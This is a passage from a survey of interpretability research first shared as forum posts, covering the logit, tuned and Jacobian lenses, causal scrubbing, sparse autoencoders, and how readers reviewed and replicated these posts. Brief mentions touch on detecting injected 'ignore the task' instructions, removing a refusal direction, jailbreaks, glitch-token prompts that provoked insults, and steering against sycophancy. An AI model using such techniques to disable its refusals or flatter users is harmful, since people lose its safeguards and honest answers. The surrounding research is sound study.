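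*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks as small as about 12,000 parameters, trained on addition modulo 10. At one setting, all ten networks grokked, but they memorised the training sums only slightly before they generalised. Nanda has also called grokking a fragile, transitional state, and warned against treating it as central to understanding how language models learn. Language models rarely train on the same text twice, while his network trained on the same 3,800 sums thousands of times.

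## Method notes, interim reports and negative results

Nanda and Lieberum's post explained a whole network, and a conference paper soon followed. Other influential posts were less ambitious. Some described a new way to look at activations, while others reported unfinished work or explained why a project had failed. Other researchers often developed these ideas further.

### What GPT-2 would predict at each layer

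A transformer makes its prediction from the residual stream at some layer plus everything that later layers add to it:

logits = W · norm(h + later updates)

Here h is the vector after that layer, W holds the stored vectors for all the tokens, and norm is the rescaling step before the output. nostalgebraist's logit lens simply drops the later updates:

lens(h) = W · norm(h)

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist tried this on the 48-layer GPT-2, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses. After "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in the middle layers and later became "oregressive". After "175", the top guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the right answer was "billion". The token that GPT-2 finally chose usually ranked near the top by the middle layers.

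The logit lens might not have worked. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still produce the same output, and the lens would show gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps one set of coordinates: each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

The post also claimed that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately. Its evidence was a sharp drop in the KL divergence from the final prediction after the first layer. But KL divergence isn't symmetric, and two readers proposed measuring from the input instead. The change after the first layer was still there but much smaller. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so the model had kept more of it than the first plots suggested. nostalgebraist added these results to the post.

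In another example, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word shows up in the lens only in the last few layers. Before then, the model must have carried it in a form that the lens couldn't display.

A reader later pointed to a paper on the language model BERT that had used nearly the same technique a few months earlier.

### Correcting the lens

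In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens worked badly on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found similar trouble with BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of these models' layers, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token.

They also found that the lens was biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average probabilities for tokens over many texts differed from the model's own averages by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token that the lens always underrates in early layers will seem to become more likely in later layers on every text, and a researcher could easily mistake that for the model computing an answer.

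The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = lens(Ah + b)

The vector b accounts for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts one layer's coordinates to the last layer's. Belrose and colleagues trained both to match the model's final prediction, not the true next token, so training does little to reward the correction for learning information that isn't in the model. Training a full set of these corrections took under an hour on eight graphics processors. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was less biased.

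Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. They looked for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, and removed each from the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model were strongly correlated (0.89), and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. This is better evidence that the two rely on the same information than a probe's accuracy alone would be.

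It was less impressive as a practical tool. When Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompts containing an instruction to ignore the task, it was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but an existing method that uses only a single middle layer matched or beat it on eight.

### What the lenses still miss

By 2025, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* described the logit lens's failure in early layers as well established. Its own checks supported using the tuned lens there.

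*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In 14 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens couldn't find the answer. A tuned lens also failed in 13 of them. For capitals in one Llama model, steering gave the right answer 88% of the time, while each lens found it 5.6% of the time. However, this version of the tuned lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately. Unlike the full matrix A, it couldn't undo a rotation, so the test doesn't rule out a mismatch of coordinates.

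In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced another successor, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like attribution patching, it uses gradients. For each layer, they measured how a small change in h affects the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

| Method | What stands in for the remaining layers | Where it comes from |
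|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | Averaged gradients, including effects on later tokens |

This lens can pick up words that the model uses later or not at all. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. The readings were still mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit in one token.

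Like probes, all three lenses only read activations, so researchers still need an intervention to show that the model uses what a lens displays.

### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

In December 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed *Causal Scrubbing*, a way to test a whole explanation of a network by intervening on its activations. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to some parts of the network. Causal scrubbing tests this by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable.

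Suppose someone claims that one attention head, in the sentence about John and Mary, passes on only the giver's name. To test this, the researcher takes the head's activation from another sentence with the same giver, such as "When John and Mary went to the park, John gave the ball to", and copies it into the original run. The prediction should barely change. If it gets worse, the head carries something the explanation leaves out. Where the explanation says a part is irrelevant, the researcher can take its activation from any input.

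Ordinary patching changes something that should matter and looks for an effect. Causal scrubbing changes everything that shouldn't matter, throughout the network, and checks that the behaviour survives. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

score = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

As a hypothetical example, a network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced might have a loss of 0.01 when intact and 0.15 when scrubbed, while guessing gives 0.69. The score is then (0.69 − 0.15) / (0.69 − 0.01), or about 79%.

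A high score means more when the explanation is specific. An explanation in which every part depends on every detail of the input permits no real swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything.

Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of a bracket-checking network and of induction in a small language model. Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

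Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues drafted causal scrubbing as a paper, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, but it doesn't seem to have had a conference version. Belrose and colleagues later used its resampling step to test the tuned lens. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampled activations a common alternative to averages in ablation experiments. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, have since published a general theory of when a simple description counts as a faithful account of a network.

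Researchers have adopted the full causal scrubbing test less readily, partly because it is hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws heavily on causal scrubbing but uses an easier test, which replaces activations with their averages. Its circuits were not fully faithful by Redwood's standard, and in early results, meeting even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing the easier test.

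The paper defends averages by arguing that unrealistic activations should usually hurt performance, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is a reasonable argument that the scores are roughly accurate. But an explanation is still incomplete if swaps it allows make the model perform worse.

### Facts without a readable mechanism

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into a harder problem when it tried to explain how a language model recalls facts. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts about the attempt, began in December 2023. The team suspected that the model stores facts in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A single neuron may then respond to many unrelated things.

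The team chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. In the second post in the series, they reduced the part of the model that does this to five MLP layers, taken from a model that had already learned the facts. These layers receive the combined tokens of a name and produce a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered dataset.

The team had found where the recall happens and had a small working model of it, but couldn't explain how the neurons in those five layers turn a name into a sport. It ruled out some simple hypotheses and understood better why the problem was hard. Still, it concluded that it had mostly failed at its original goal.

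The comparison with modular addition suggests one reason. A single formula explains all 12,769 sums, but no formula gives an athlete's sport from his name. The five layers work like a lookup table, and a table of unrelated facts may have no shorter description than the table itself. One reader of the series suggested, however, that models might store some facts by exploiting coincidences with others, much as people use mnemonics.

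This failure concerns one kind of fact and doesn't rule out a neuron-level account. But later research on factual recall has also found that many neurons contribute to a fact, none of them holds all of it, and some serve several kinds of fact. Models also reach an answer by adding up separate contributions that may each be too weak alone. Explaining recall through single neurons therefore looks unpromising, and researchers had already begun to look for better units.

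### Recovering hidden directions from toy data

A year before the *Fact Finding* posts, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested one way to undo superposition. They published the work as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

They began with artificial activations, made by adding together a few directions at a time from a known list. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to recover the list from the activations alone. The autoencoder rewrites each activation y as a combination of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths c₁, c₂ and so on. Training minimises

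‖y − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, known as an L1 penalty, favours explanations that use few directions. Suppose two neurons carry three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The activation (0.6, 0.8) could be a mixture of the first two features, with a penalty of (0.6 + 0.8)λ = 1.4λ, or the third feature alone, with a penalty of λ. An autoencoder that has learned the third direction therefore has a lower loss on this activation.

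To score the result, they took each true direction, found the learned direction closest to it and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means the autoencoder found every true direction. They trained many autoencoders with different values of λ and different numbers of learned directions. This very simple method could recover the true directions, contrary to some initial expectations.

It was unclear whether the results on toy data would carry over to real networks. Nobody has a list of the true directions in a language model, and the interim report found substantial differences between its results on toy data and on real activations. In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported that results from a tiny language model looked much more like those from the toy data. They estimated, very tentatively, that a layer of 64 neurons held at least 512 features.

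A partly different team, which included Sharkey, presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop and then published it at ICLR as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

Since they had no true directions to compare with, they used indirect tests. One was an automated scoring method from OpenAI, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts from the description when the feature will be active. According to their 2023 preprint, the autoencoders also located the features involved in a given task more precisely than other methods. In a few case studies, changing a feature had predictable effects on the model's output.

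Researchers at Anthropic had been working independently on the same approach. They split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,000 features, and by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's team then asked whether the features were useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They wanted a detector that would still work on kinds of requests absent from its training data.

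Probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. There was good reason to expect the autoencoders to help, because a linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that fits only an accident of the training examples. A probe limited to a set of meaningful features might have generalised better. After these results, the team decided to put less effort into basic research on sparse autoencoders. The researchers didn't think the material suited a paper, so they posted it on the forum.

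*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered a broader set of tasks and reached a similar result. Probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat other methods, even in difficult conditions. The autoencoders at first seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple alternatives turned out to do about as well. The paper was considerably more negative than a forum post on the same project a few months earlier.

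Other researchers found that common quality scores for sparse autoencoder features were broadly similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025). A good score therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features, as the interim report had. In the ICML conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The artificial data and the autoencoders differ from those of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, so the two results don't contradict each other. The newer result shows that success on one toy dataset is weak evidence of success on another, and that an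 autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong directions.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that autoencoders may be worse than other methods at acting on concepts researchers already know, but are especially useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits the DeepMind result well, because harmful intent is a known concept with labelled examples, which suits a linear probe. But it doesn't remove the problem with recovery. If most of an autoencoder's directions are wrong, researchers will need other tests to identify which discoveries are real.

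## How forum posts were checked before and after publication

Conference referees read a paper before publication, but most people who checked a forum post did so publicly after it was posted, examining whichever parts interested them.

### Draft readers and shared code

Nanda thanked Chris Olah, Martin Wattenberg, David Bau and Kenneth Li for comments and advice on his Othello post. Li and Wattenberg had co-written the paper that the post corrected, so they knew the network well and had good reason to look for mistakes. Olah had predicted the result. Li had released the network, its data and the code, so Nanda could test the disputed claim on the original network.

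The refusal post's draft readers were closer to the project. Nina Rimsky, who reviewed it with Daniel Paleka, had guided the earlier work it grew out of. The two supervisors, Nanda and Wes Gurnee, edited the text. The post still had no related work section when it was published. Authors choose their own draft readers and don't have to publish the readers' comments, so outsiders can't tell which parts anyone checked.

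Most authors also shared code. Nanda's grokking post came with a notebook, a web page where readers could run the project's code and view interactive plots. The refusal post also linked to a notebook, but Arditi explained in the comments that the team had used different software for its experiments and had rewritten the demonstration for clarity. Readers who ran it were therefore testing the method rather than reproducing the reported numbers.

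Rumbelow and Watkins had no model to share. Anyone could try their prompts in ChatGPT until OpenAI changed it, which happened within nine days.

### What readers wrote

The table sorts 61 comments from four threads by purpose. It leaves out replies and anything by a post's own authors. A comment that fits several columns counts only in the leftmost one. The sample is not random, and another person might sort some borderline cases differently.

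| Post | Pointer to other work | Correction or objection | New evidence or code | Question or suggestion | Praise or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | 4 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Grokking | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Steering Llama 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Refusal | 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 12 | 25 | 4 |

Very few of these readers offered only praise. The largest group asked questions or suggested experiments for others to run. Nearly all the new evidence came from the glitch-token thread, probably because readers needed only a web browser to produce it.

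The corrections varied in importance. One reader of the grokking post noticed that it called the loss on unseen data "low" where it should have said "high". Another reader pointed out that the refusal team had misdescribed a paper it cited, and Arditi agreed to fix the text. Some corrections were wrong. A reader found harmless strings, such as advice to be careful on public Wi-Fi, in a list of supposedly harmful ones. Arditi replied that the team hadn't used that list, though he agreed that the collection it came from was not very good.

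### Pointers to earlier work

One reader told Rumbelow and Watkins that Universal Adversarial Triggers, a 2019 paper, had done the same thing as their post. The reader said it had searched for the worst possible prompt to feed a model and used the results to analyse GPT-2 and other models. Another commenter skimmed the paper, couldn't find anything like " SolidGoldMagikarp" in it, and asked whether the comparison was meant to cover only one part of the post. Someone else, apparently one of the post's authors, thanked the first reader and said they hadn't known about the paper.

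Both readers had a point, because the post described both a way to generate prompts and the strange tokens found in the process. The 2019 paper was earlier work on generating prompts but, as far as the second reader could see, not on the tokens. The exchange consisted of three short comments and did not undermine the claim to have discovered the tokens.

Another reader passed on a colleague's view that the tokens were an example of hubness, in which a few points in a space with many dimensions are the nearest neighbours of a surprisingly large number of others. Researchers in music retrieval had puzzled over why the Joni Mitchell song "Don Juan's Reckless Daughter" came up so often in their searches. Hubness fits the way Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding the same strings near the centres of their clusters, but it doesn't explain why a model can't repeat them.

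The argument over credit in the comments on the refusal post was much less friendly. A co-author of Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper posted a message from Zou saying that a section of the paper "shows exactly this". Arditi first defended the post as different work, but within two days his team had added a section on related work and removed the instructions for citing the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up. Arthur Conmy, a researcher who knew the team, wrote that the complaint had improved the post, but that changing the experimental setup and extending it to larger models was valuable original work.

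The person who posted the complaint said that its score had quickly fallen to −18 and that LessWrong users regularly ganged up on him when he brought up academic standards. Voters may have been reacting to his tone or to his charge that the work was a duplicate, but they also lowered the score of a comment that had correctly identified missing citations.

### An objection that its author withdrew

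One reader of the grokking post argued that the phase changes Nanda used to explain grokking were an artefact of AdamW, the procedure used to train his network. AdamW combines weight decay with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

The argument used a toy model with 100 training examples and 101 weights, all starting at zero. Each of the first 100 weights stores the answer to one example, and the last weight is a rule that works for all of them. If every right answer is 1, the model fits example i when

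wᵢ + w₁₀₁ = 1.

Many combinations satisfy this, and the training procedure determines which one the model reaches:

| Solution | Each memorising weight | General weight | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise everything | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Use only the rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Adam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.02 |

The general weight affects all 100 predictions, so its gradient is 100 times as large as any other weight's. Plain gradient descent therefore changes it far more than the others. Adam divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient, so all the weights move at the same speed and meet the condition when each reaches one half. The reader thought that weight decay would then slowly move the model from that solution towards the general rule, and that this was the jump Nanda had seen.

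On 19 January 2023, five months after the post appeared, the reader withdrew the argument. Once weight decay has made the predictions too low, the gradients push the weights back up, and the reader had assumed that this push would be stronger for the general weight. But Adam evens out that difference as well, so the weights stay near one half.

The reader had also run the toy model. When each step used all the examples, the general weight behaved like the others. With random batches of ten, the memorising weights had noisier gradients and ended up smaller, but this happened from the beginning, with no late jump.

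The reader placed the retraction above the original argument and left both visible. It refutes this toy argument, but not the general idea that the training procedure matters. Chan, who co-wrote the grokking paper, later wrote that its account had left out training dynamics that seem important. He also suspected that the team had struggled to get results with plain gradient descent plus momentum because the starting weights were badly chosen. These are useful corrections to a published paper, but he made them in a long thread under the refusal post, where few people interested in grokking would look.

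### The dispute over finetuning

In a forum post on steering Llama 2, Turner claimed that adding a sycophancy vector outperformed both prompting with a few examples and finetuning, and that the benefits added up when the methods were combined.

To compare steering with finetuning, the team used the same multiple-choice questions for both and finetuned only one layer. The finetuned models chose the intended answer to more than 95% of new questions. Claude 2 then judged how sycophantic the models' open-ended replies were. According to the post, steering did better on these replies.

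A reader brought up an older exchange in which Turner was excited that steering seemed to reduce flattery beyond what Meta had achieved by finetuning Llama 2. Ryan Greenblatt had replied that Meta probably hadn't tried to reduce it, and that training against flattery would make it go away. The reader thought the new results proved Greenblatt right, because finetuning had removed nearly all the flattery and steering had no measurable further effect.

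Turner answered that he had predicted that the two methods' benefits would add up, not that steering would win. Both methods had reduced sycophancy to about zero on the test questions, so steering had no room to add anything. He offered to rerun the experiment on harder questions. Another reader then showed that the only evidence for combining the methods came from making the models *more* sycophantic, and someone replying for the team agreed that they would need a harder test for reducing sycophancy. After talking privately with Greenblatt, Turner edited the post so that it no longer singled Greenblatt out.

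The comparison with prompting had problems too. One reader noticed that examples of unsycophantic answers had made a model slightly more sycophantic, and suggested telling it not to flatter. A member of the team accepted the criticism. Nobody had tuned the prompts, and every test had used the same system prompt, which already included an instruction to be honest.

The commenters correctly identified the main weakness, which is that a test on which both methods score zero can't show which is better at reducing flattery or whether they work better together. Nobody in the discussion reported results from the harder test, and the post's opening still says that steering outperforms finetuning. *AxBench* later found that finetuning outperformed steering on other models and a different task.

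### Replication by readers

Readers began reproducing the glitch-token results almost immediately. One got ChatGPT to substitute wrong words and stop early, but couldn't reproduce the insults or religious language. The same reader later got bizarre output from GPT-3 in OpenAI's playground. Another ran a list of tokens through a smaller GPT-3 model with a fixed prompt and found another anomaly, "herical".

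A third reader reported that OpenAI's models gave varying replies at temperature 0 even with ordinary prompts, because the probabilities of likely tokens could shift by about 1% between requests. The glitch tokens had probably made an existing effect easier to see.

Some commenters had first-hand knowledge that no referee would have had. The creator of a bot called TPPStreamerBot said that it copied a streamer's chat messages to Reddit, which explains the odd username among the tokens. A man who said he was the developer behind the token " gmaxwell" guessed that OpenAI had filtered out text that mentioned him, but nobody outside the company could check this.

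Other readers wrote their own posts. EleutherAI published its comparison of Instruct models with their base models on 9 February 2023, four days after the first glitch-token post. The comparison independently confirmed that the tokens caused strange behaviour and put them to a new use. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* followed up the finding that many of the tokens lay near the centre of the embeddings. It offered an openly partial explanation, which didn't cover some of the weird tokens and left unclear why the model had learned such embeddings.

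Checking the refusal result took more skill. One reader reproduced it in several models but had trouble with Llama 3. Arditi supplied the missing settings and said that choosing the direction was the part of the method he was least satisfied with. Another reader rewrote the notebook to run on Llama 3 with different software.

A third reader tested whether removing the direction damaged the model's general ability. Perplexity on a standard text fell from 9.75 to 9.22, suggesting that the altered model was slightly better. But the reader had stored the original model's weights less precisely than the altered model's, and somebody else pointed out that Llama 3 is unusually sensitive to lower precision. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether removing the direction did any damage. The benchmark tests in the paper later addressed that question.

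### Votes, curation and the yearly review

Votes and curation affect how many people see a post, and so how many might check it. *Glitch Tokens*, a LessWrong page that collects posts on the subject, lists 679 points and 206 comments for the first post by Rumbelow and Watkins. Their third post, which traced where the strings came from, has 91 points and 35 comments. One reader liked the first post but was baffled that it had become the tenth-highest-scoring post in the site's history. Another called glitch tokens an oddity of how the model splits up text.

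More rigorous versions of a result often got less attention. The LessWrong profile of lisathiergart, who co-wrote the steering work, shows 439 points and 98 comments for the post on steering GPT-2 XL. *ActAdd*, the post announcing the paper version with "a few systematic tests" added, drew 105 points and three comments. The announcement of the paper on the maze network drew no comments. Some readers may have felt they had already discussed the work, but almost no one examined the new tests on the forum.

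LessWrong's yearly review encourages users to return to old posts, write reviews and vote. It happens well after publication, so the refusal post from April 2024 became eligible only at the end of 2025. The site prominently features the top fifty or so posts. It has also shown a prediction market on whether a post would make the list, to try to reward lasting value earlier.

Reviewers judge a post's importance better than they test its claims. A reviewer of the first glitch-token post accepted the explanation that the tokens were rare in training, and drew a lesson about how strangely AI systems might behave on unfamiliar inputs. As far as the reviewer knew, the problem was entirely or mostly gone from newer versions of the models. That would be too optimistic about language models in general, because Land and Bartolo found that such tokens were widespread.

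Nanda reviewed his own grokking post. He was proud of it as proof that researchers could reverse-engineer a trained network, but he thought people often overrated it and were too interested in the particular algorithm. An author can give this context better than anyone else, but a self-review doesn't replace an independent check.

### Comments compared with conference review

The changes between a post and its conference version are only indirect evidence of what review adds, because authors also improve a paper on their own before they submit it. Nanda thought the writing, ideas and experiments in the grokking paper had become much better, but he credited this largely to Chan's skill. He found the process tedious and wasn't sure it had been worth the effort.

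The biggest addition to that paper was the test on 31 more networks. None of the nine grokking comments in the table asked whether other networks learned the same algorithm, although the answer determined how far the result applied. Readers often raised more interesting points, proposing different explanations of grokking, asking about similar experiences in human learning and suggesting new training schemes.

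Comments on the refusal post anticipated the paper more closely. Readers asked whether the altered models kept their general ability and how jailbreaks affected the refusal direction, and the paper covered both. One sceptic, as a referee might, wanted a comparison with well-tuned existing methods, and offered at least two hours of advice on how to make it convincing.

Commenters on a forum post can't check claims that first appear in a later paper. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) made a state-of-the-art claim that was withdrawn in the ICLR version. The original post on GPT-2 XL didn't include this claim, so readers could not have caught it in the 98 comments there. Referees receive the current version of a paper with all its claims, while forum readers may have stopped following the work by the time a claim changes.

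Open comments are faster than conference review and draw on a wider range of people. The refusal team corrected its account of earlier work within two days, while conference reviews usually take months. Anyone can also read the objections and replies and judge who had the better argument.

Commenters on a forum post choose what they read, and none of them has to assess the whole work. Twenty people may discuss the most surprising example without checking the main comparison. Authors can also agree that a test was unfair and leave the headline unchanged. Referees miss errors too, but they have to recommend for or against the whole paper, and authors who want it accepted usually have to respond. A thread with few objections is therefore weak evidence that a result is sound, especially if the post attracted little interest.

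## How posts were cited and turned into papers

Nine of the eleven findings below led to a paper, though the people who wrote the post didn't always write the paper. The months given are the time between the post and the first preprint.

| Finding | Post | First preprint | Months | Venue | Who wrote the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | August 2020 | March 2023 | 31 | Preprint only | Others |
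| Modular addition | August 2022 | January 2023 | 5 | ICLR 2023 | The post's authors, with others |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | September 2023 | 9 | ICLR 2024 | A partly different team |
| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | May 2024 | 15 | EMNLP 2024 | Others |
| Maze network | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 | Preprint only | The post's authors |
| Othello board state | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 | BlackboxNLP 2023 | The post's author, with two others |
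| Steering GPT-2 XL | May 2023 | August 2023 | 3 | Submitted to ICLR 2025 | The post's authors |
| Attribution patching | 2022 to June 2023 (sources differ) | October 2023 | At least 4 | NeurIPS 2023 workshop, BlackboxNLP 2024 | Others |
| Factual recall | December 2023 | None | – | – | – |
| Refusal direction | April 2024 | June 2024 | 2 | NeurIPS 2024 | The post's authors |
| Probes for harmful intent | March 2025 | None | – | – | – |

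These are some of the best-known posts in the field, so they can't show how often an ordinary post becomes a paper.

### Who wrote the paper

When a post's authors wrote the paper themselves, the preprint followed two to seven months later. The refusal paper was the quickest because the team was already working on the paper when they posted the preview. The Othello paper took six months, although Nanda estimated that the core results of his post took about 20 hours. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper in December 2023.

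Papers by other people usually built on a post instead of presenting its findings in full. Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens, Land and Bartolo built a detector for under-trained tokens, and Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits. Readers who want the original case for the logit lens or attribution patching therefore still need the posts, while the refusal paper mostly replaces its preview post.

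Google DeepMind's team left its largely negative results on factual recall and on probes for harmful intent as posts.

### Two rejections from arXiv

In 2022, a forum author argued that many posts could easily go on arXiv, perhaps with no more work than making a PDF and spending an hour on the submission. Nanda tried this with his grokking post, printing the web page to a PDF (very crudely, by his own account). arXiv's moderators refused it as a "Blog post", a type of content they don't accept.

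He had also paid someone about $200 to set the post in LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine-learning papers use. arXiv's moderators rejected that version too, and he gave up for the time being. He took this as evidence that putting a post on arXiv isn't easy, though he thought it might still be worth the effort.

Several readers blamed the formatting, and one of them reported that an arXiv moderator had liked the analysis. The second rejection makes formatting a less convincing explanation, since the LaTeX version looked more like a paper, though it may still have read like a blog post.

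arXiv finally accepted the rewritten paper with Chan and others. ICLR made it a spotlight paper, as it does with a minority of the papers it accepts. The text, the evidence and the list of authors had all changed, so outsiders can't tell which change satisfied arXiv's moderators.

Another author hired someone to write scripts to convert a long series of posts on brain-like AI for arXiv, which rejected the result without saying why. He suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of fields. He put the document on OSF, another repository, instead. A researcher with 28 papers on arXiv, however, had never had a problem there and usually spent less than 15 minutes on a submission.

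Looking back, Nanda thought the conference paper had improved the work, made the result look more legitimate, and made it easier to cite. But he guessed that publishing at ICLR accounted for less than half of the post's effect in drawing people into the field, and that going viral on Twitter had mattered much more. He also regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix.

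### Hours spent on conversion

One reply to the 2022 proposal suggested as a rule of thumb that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably shouldn't go on arXiv. The researcher who wrote it was worried about annoying the moderators, who had told some professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project.

By that standard, the Othello post would probably have stayed off arXiv, even though its write-up took much longer than the 20 hours of core research. Another forum author gave a counterexample from his own work, a post on Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it) that he had helped turn into an arXiv paper. The post had taken far less than 300 hours of specific work, not counting earlier thinking. The paper received seven citations in its first year and about fifty more by 2022.

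He and a co-author also gave some of the few available figures for the cost of conversion:

| Work | Original | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Types of Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
| Why people work on agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by the post's author, plus 20 to 60 by the co-author |
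| A model of the arguments about AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of editing, for about $2,000 |

Converting the second of these into a paper took the post's author more than four times as long as writing the post. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the reading and thinking had happened during another project. Including the co-author's time, the conversion took up to 150 hours.

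The co-author thought the time spent on additional writing, figures and citations was valuable, but not the time spent making the style more scholarly and struggling with LaTeX's margins. A converter that handled the formatting would therefore have saved only part of the effort. A developer of the forums had nearly finished a feature that exported posts as academic-looking PDFs, but shelved it after running into a problem.

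### The argument over publishing

The 2022 proposal's author expected arXiv to bring alignment research more readers, including people outside the field who might criticise it or build on it. Citations would then attract more readers. He thought most LessWrong posts should stay on LessWrong.

In 2023, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at a university, made a stronger case for publishing at machine-learning conferences. He described urging safety researchers outside universities to do so. They told him that they already talked to everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they had no time to learn. He replied that they were missing people they had never met, some of whom might have useful expertise. He concluded that funders should support researchers only if they produced work that outsiders could read and assess.

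Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation. He argued that researchers who don't publish gain a protected position in their subject, since newcomers have to come to them and no better-qualified competitor turns up to make their work obsolete. Several readers rejected this, pointing out that anyone can follow a link to a forum post and that posts are often easier to read than papers. One added that an author who only posts is more exposed to having an idea stolen and will certainly get fewer citations. Krueger answered that he was describing incentives people might not notice, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

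The most substantial objection was that aiming for conferences could leave less time for research. One researcher, who worked on alignment and neuroscience, thought it could halve the amount of research some people did, or do more harm if it changed what they chose to study. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, but he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent the same time writing journal papers. He thought university researchers would bring the best ideas from the forums to a wider audience anyway.

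Another forum author replied that this was the wrong calculation, because the person who writes a paper puts in the effort while most of the benefit goes to other people. Researchers who consider only their own interests will therefore publish too little. He also warned that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that their work repeats something already known. On the first point, the objector fairly answered that academic careers create the opposite incentive. Academics often split results into too many papers and exaggerate how original the results are.

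Neither side had much data. Nanda's experience with the grokking paper supports the claim that research can find its audience without a conference, but also the claim that preparing a paper improves the research. The objector was unusually active in seeking out neuroscientists, as his opponent pointed out, and a young researcher without a doctorate would find it harder to be taken seriously that way. About two years later, a reviewer of Krueger's post thought the community had moved significantly towards publishing.

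### Why posts are hard to cite

A paper can cite a post like any other web page, but scholarly indexes may not recognise the post. In early 2023, a LessWrong user asked for a button to generate a reference in BibTeX, the format most machine-learning authors use. The mathematics site MathOverflow already had one. Nanda thought the button would be easy to add but only mildly useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts.

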